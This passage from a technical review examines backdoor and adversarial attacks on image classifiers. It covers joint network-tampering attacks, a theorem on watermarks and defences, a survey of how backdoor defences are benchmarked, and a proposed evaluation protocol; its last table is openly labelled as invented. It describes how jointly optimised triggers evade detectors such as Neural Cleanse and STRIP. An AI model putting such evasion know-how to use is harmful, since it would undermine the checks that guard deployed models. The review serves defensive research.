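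That saving matters less than it seems, because changing only the GTSRB network lowered its overall accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points. The gain in attack strength is more worrying. On ISIC, Pang and colleagues limited both the image change and the damage to other predictions to 20% of what the separate attacks needed. Under these limits, the wrong label's probability reached about 0.25 with PGD alone, about 0.4 with tampering alone and above 0.8 with the joint attack.

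A geometric argument explains why a small image change can save so much damage. To misclassify one image, a tampered network has to bend its decision boundary around that image, which also changes its answers nearby. Pang and colleagues model the affected region as a shallow cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions. If the attacker first moves the image a share z of the way to the original boundary, the volume of the cap falls to about

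$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

of its previous size. With d = 50 and z = 0.1, this is 0.9²⁵·⁵, or about 7%, so moving the image a tenth of the way avoids about 93% of the side effects. The calculation assumes a flat boundary and evenly spread images, and the savings measured on real networks were smaller.

Pang and colleagues then tried adversarial fine-tuning on the tampered networks. It made the networks much more robust to PGD but did not reliably stop the joint attack. On ISIC, PGD with a perturbation of up to 0.03 succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack with a perturbation of at most 0.001 succeeded nearly 80% of the time.

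Every perturbation of size 0.001 is also within a budget of 0.03. If both attacks used the same images and target labels, PGD must have missed many perturbations it was allowed to use, and the network's robust accuracy was overstated. If they used different images, the low PGD success rate is weak evidence about the images the attacker cared about. A fair comparison would run a strong attack with the same budget and target on the same images, before and after tampering.

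The result is consistent with the successful repairs in the previous section, because those removed triggers that worked on many images. Here the attacker altered the network for one chosen image, as in targeted poisoning, and fine-tuning on other images may never change the decision boundary near that image.

Pang and colleagues also improved an ordinary backdoor attack by adjusting the trigger and the network together. On GTSRB, with the same trigger size and transparency, the success rate was 39 percentage points higher than when they designed the trigger first. The improved triggers were harder for Neural Cleanse and STRIP to detect. A detector that combined the two methods did only slightly better than STRIP alone, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it missed every AdvTrojan image at a 2% false-alarm rate.

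### What can theory guarantee?

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* asks whether some tasks must allow hidden behaviour or undetectable attacks, whichever training method a developer uses. It proves that every classification task that is learnable with a given amount of computation allows at least one of three things:

- A watermark lets the owner of a model recognise copies of it. The owner can build one from a backdoor, by planting hidden mistakes and later checking whether a suspected copy makes them too. The test images must look like ordinary data, and someone with much less computation than the owner must be unable to remove the mistakes.
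- An adversarial defence is an accurate classifier combined with a detector. If an attacker with much less computation sends it images, either the classifier makes few errors or the detector raises an alarm. The detector must not raise alarms on ordinary data.
- A transferable attack produces images that look like ordinary data and cause too many errors in every model trained with comparable computation. The attacker does not need to see the model.

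The proof sets up a game between a watermark maker and a remover. If the remover does well enough, its strategy can also serve as a defence. The defender trains a classifier, runs the remover on each set of incoming images, and raises an alarm if the remover detects a test or if the remover's answers differ too often from the classifier's. If the remover does badly, the task has either a watermark or a transferable attack.

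If the task takes S operations to learn, the defence is guaranteed only against attackers that use somewhat fewer than √S operations. For S = 10¹², that is fewer than a million. The paper's rule of thumb is that a defender needs about the square of the attacker's computation.

The theorem's "at least one" allows for more than one, and the paper describes tasks that have both a watermark and a defence. The theorem therefore does not prove that robust models are easier to backdoor. The paper also constructs a transferable attack using fully homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on data without decrypting it. In that example, one input can have several correct outputs, so it falls outside the ordinary classification setting of the main theorem.

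The theorem offers few practical predictions about trained image classifiers. It concerns whether suitable algorithms exist, while a developer needs to know what PGD training does to a particular network. It also does not identify which of the three options CIFAR-10 allows. The theorem requires attacks to be hard to tell from ordinary data but does not limit their size in L-infinity or L2. A bright checkerboard in a corner would be easy to tell from ordinary data, so the theorem's defender could reject the image, whereas the usual robust-accuracy tests do not allow a classifier to reject images. The theorem does support a practical requirement to state how much computation the attacker and the defender have.

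### How the choice of tests changes the winner

The choice of benchmarks can make a defence look much better than it is. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the full thousand-class ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, and few papers tested clean-label poison.

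About 58% of the papers in the review considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy (about 48% at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences). Accuracy under PGD is not among the common metrics in the review, so readers of a typical backdoor paper could not tell whether its defence made evasion easier.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and four network architectures. AIBD is a defence that developers apply after training.

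| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 32.0% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

Judged by attack success alone, AIBD would rank first at every poisoning rate in the table, but it left a network that was useless even without poison. I-BAU did better than neural attention distillation at 0.5% and worse at 5%, so their order depends on which poisoning rate a paper uses.

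The averages also cover different attacks at different poisoning rates. Narcissus uses clean labels, so it can poison only images from the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. The averages at 5% and 20% poisoning therefore leave it out. Narcissus was one of the hardest attacks to stop, so its absence may be the only reason neural attention distillation seems to improve at higher rates.

A defence that works on one dataset can also fail on another. The filtering method Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it kept clean accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 1%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy to 12.6% even when there was no poison. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some results. A developer who does not know the attack would also find it difficult to tune these settings.

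Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

### A joint test

A useful test of adversarial training would train networks with the same recipe on clean data and on several kinds of poisoned data, then report five results for each dataset:

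1. Clean accuracy, including accuracy on the target class, because a network that rarely predicts that class can make a backdoor look weak.
2. Robust accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack, with its norm and budget.
3. Attack success for each trigger type and poisoning rate, without averaging them. For clean-label poison, the poisoned share of the target class is also necessary. The opposite results for clean-label patches at a training budget of 16/255 show how hard it is to compare experiments with different doses.
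4. Accuracy on images that contain both the trigger and a perturbation, with the perturbation computed after adding the trigger. If the attacker wants a particular label, the test should also report how often the combined attack produces it.
5. The same measurements on an unpoisoned network, including those with the trigger. A trigger can hide part of the object, and this control shows how many errors it causes without a backdoor.

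At least one attack should be designed against the training method in use, and every result should come from several runs.

The following figures are invented results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. The unpoisoned network has 83% clean and 47% robust accuracy. Figures in brackets are its results with the same trigger, and the last two columns exclude images of the target class.

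| Poison and share of the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success, trigger alone | Accuracy, trigger and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels, 1% | 83% | 47% | 99% (2%) | 0% (45%) |
| Patch, correct labels, 0.5% (5% of the target class) | 83% | 47% | 35% (2%) | 12% (45%) |
| Blended picture, wrong labels, 5% | 82% | 46% | 4% (2%) | 38% (40%) |
| AdvTrojan-style trigger, 10% | 82% | 45% | 2% (2%) | 1% (45%) |

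Clean and robust accuracy would not reveal any of these backdoors. The trigger test reveals the two patches, but only the combined attack reveals the backdoor in the last row. The blended picture makes every image harder to recognise, so the unpoisoned network does almost as badly as the poisoned one. Without this control, the poisoned network's 38% accuracy could be mistaken for evidence of a backdoor, because its robust accuracy is 46%.

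Such a test takes a lot of compute. Four triggers at three poisoning rates, with three runs each, require adversarially training 36 poisoned networks and three controls. Researchers could train fewer networks by testing every trigger at one rate first, then varying the rate only for the triggers that still work.

The test is useful for comparing training methods, because the researcher plants the triggers and knows what they look like. A developer who receives a trained network from someone else does not know which trigger to add before running PGD. Liu and colleagues modified Neural Cleanse to search for triggers that make a network vulnerable to perturbations, but the modified version flagged no class in the AdvTrojan network.
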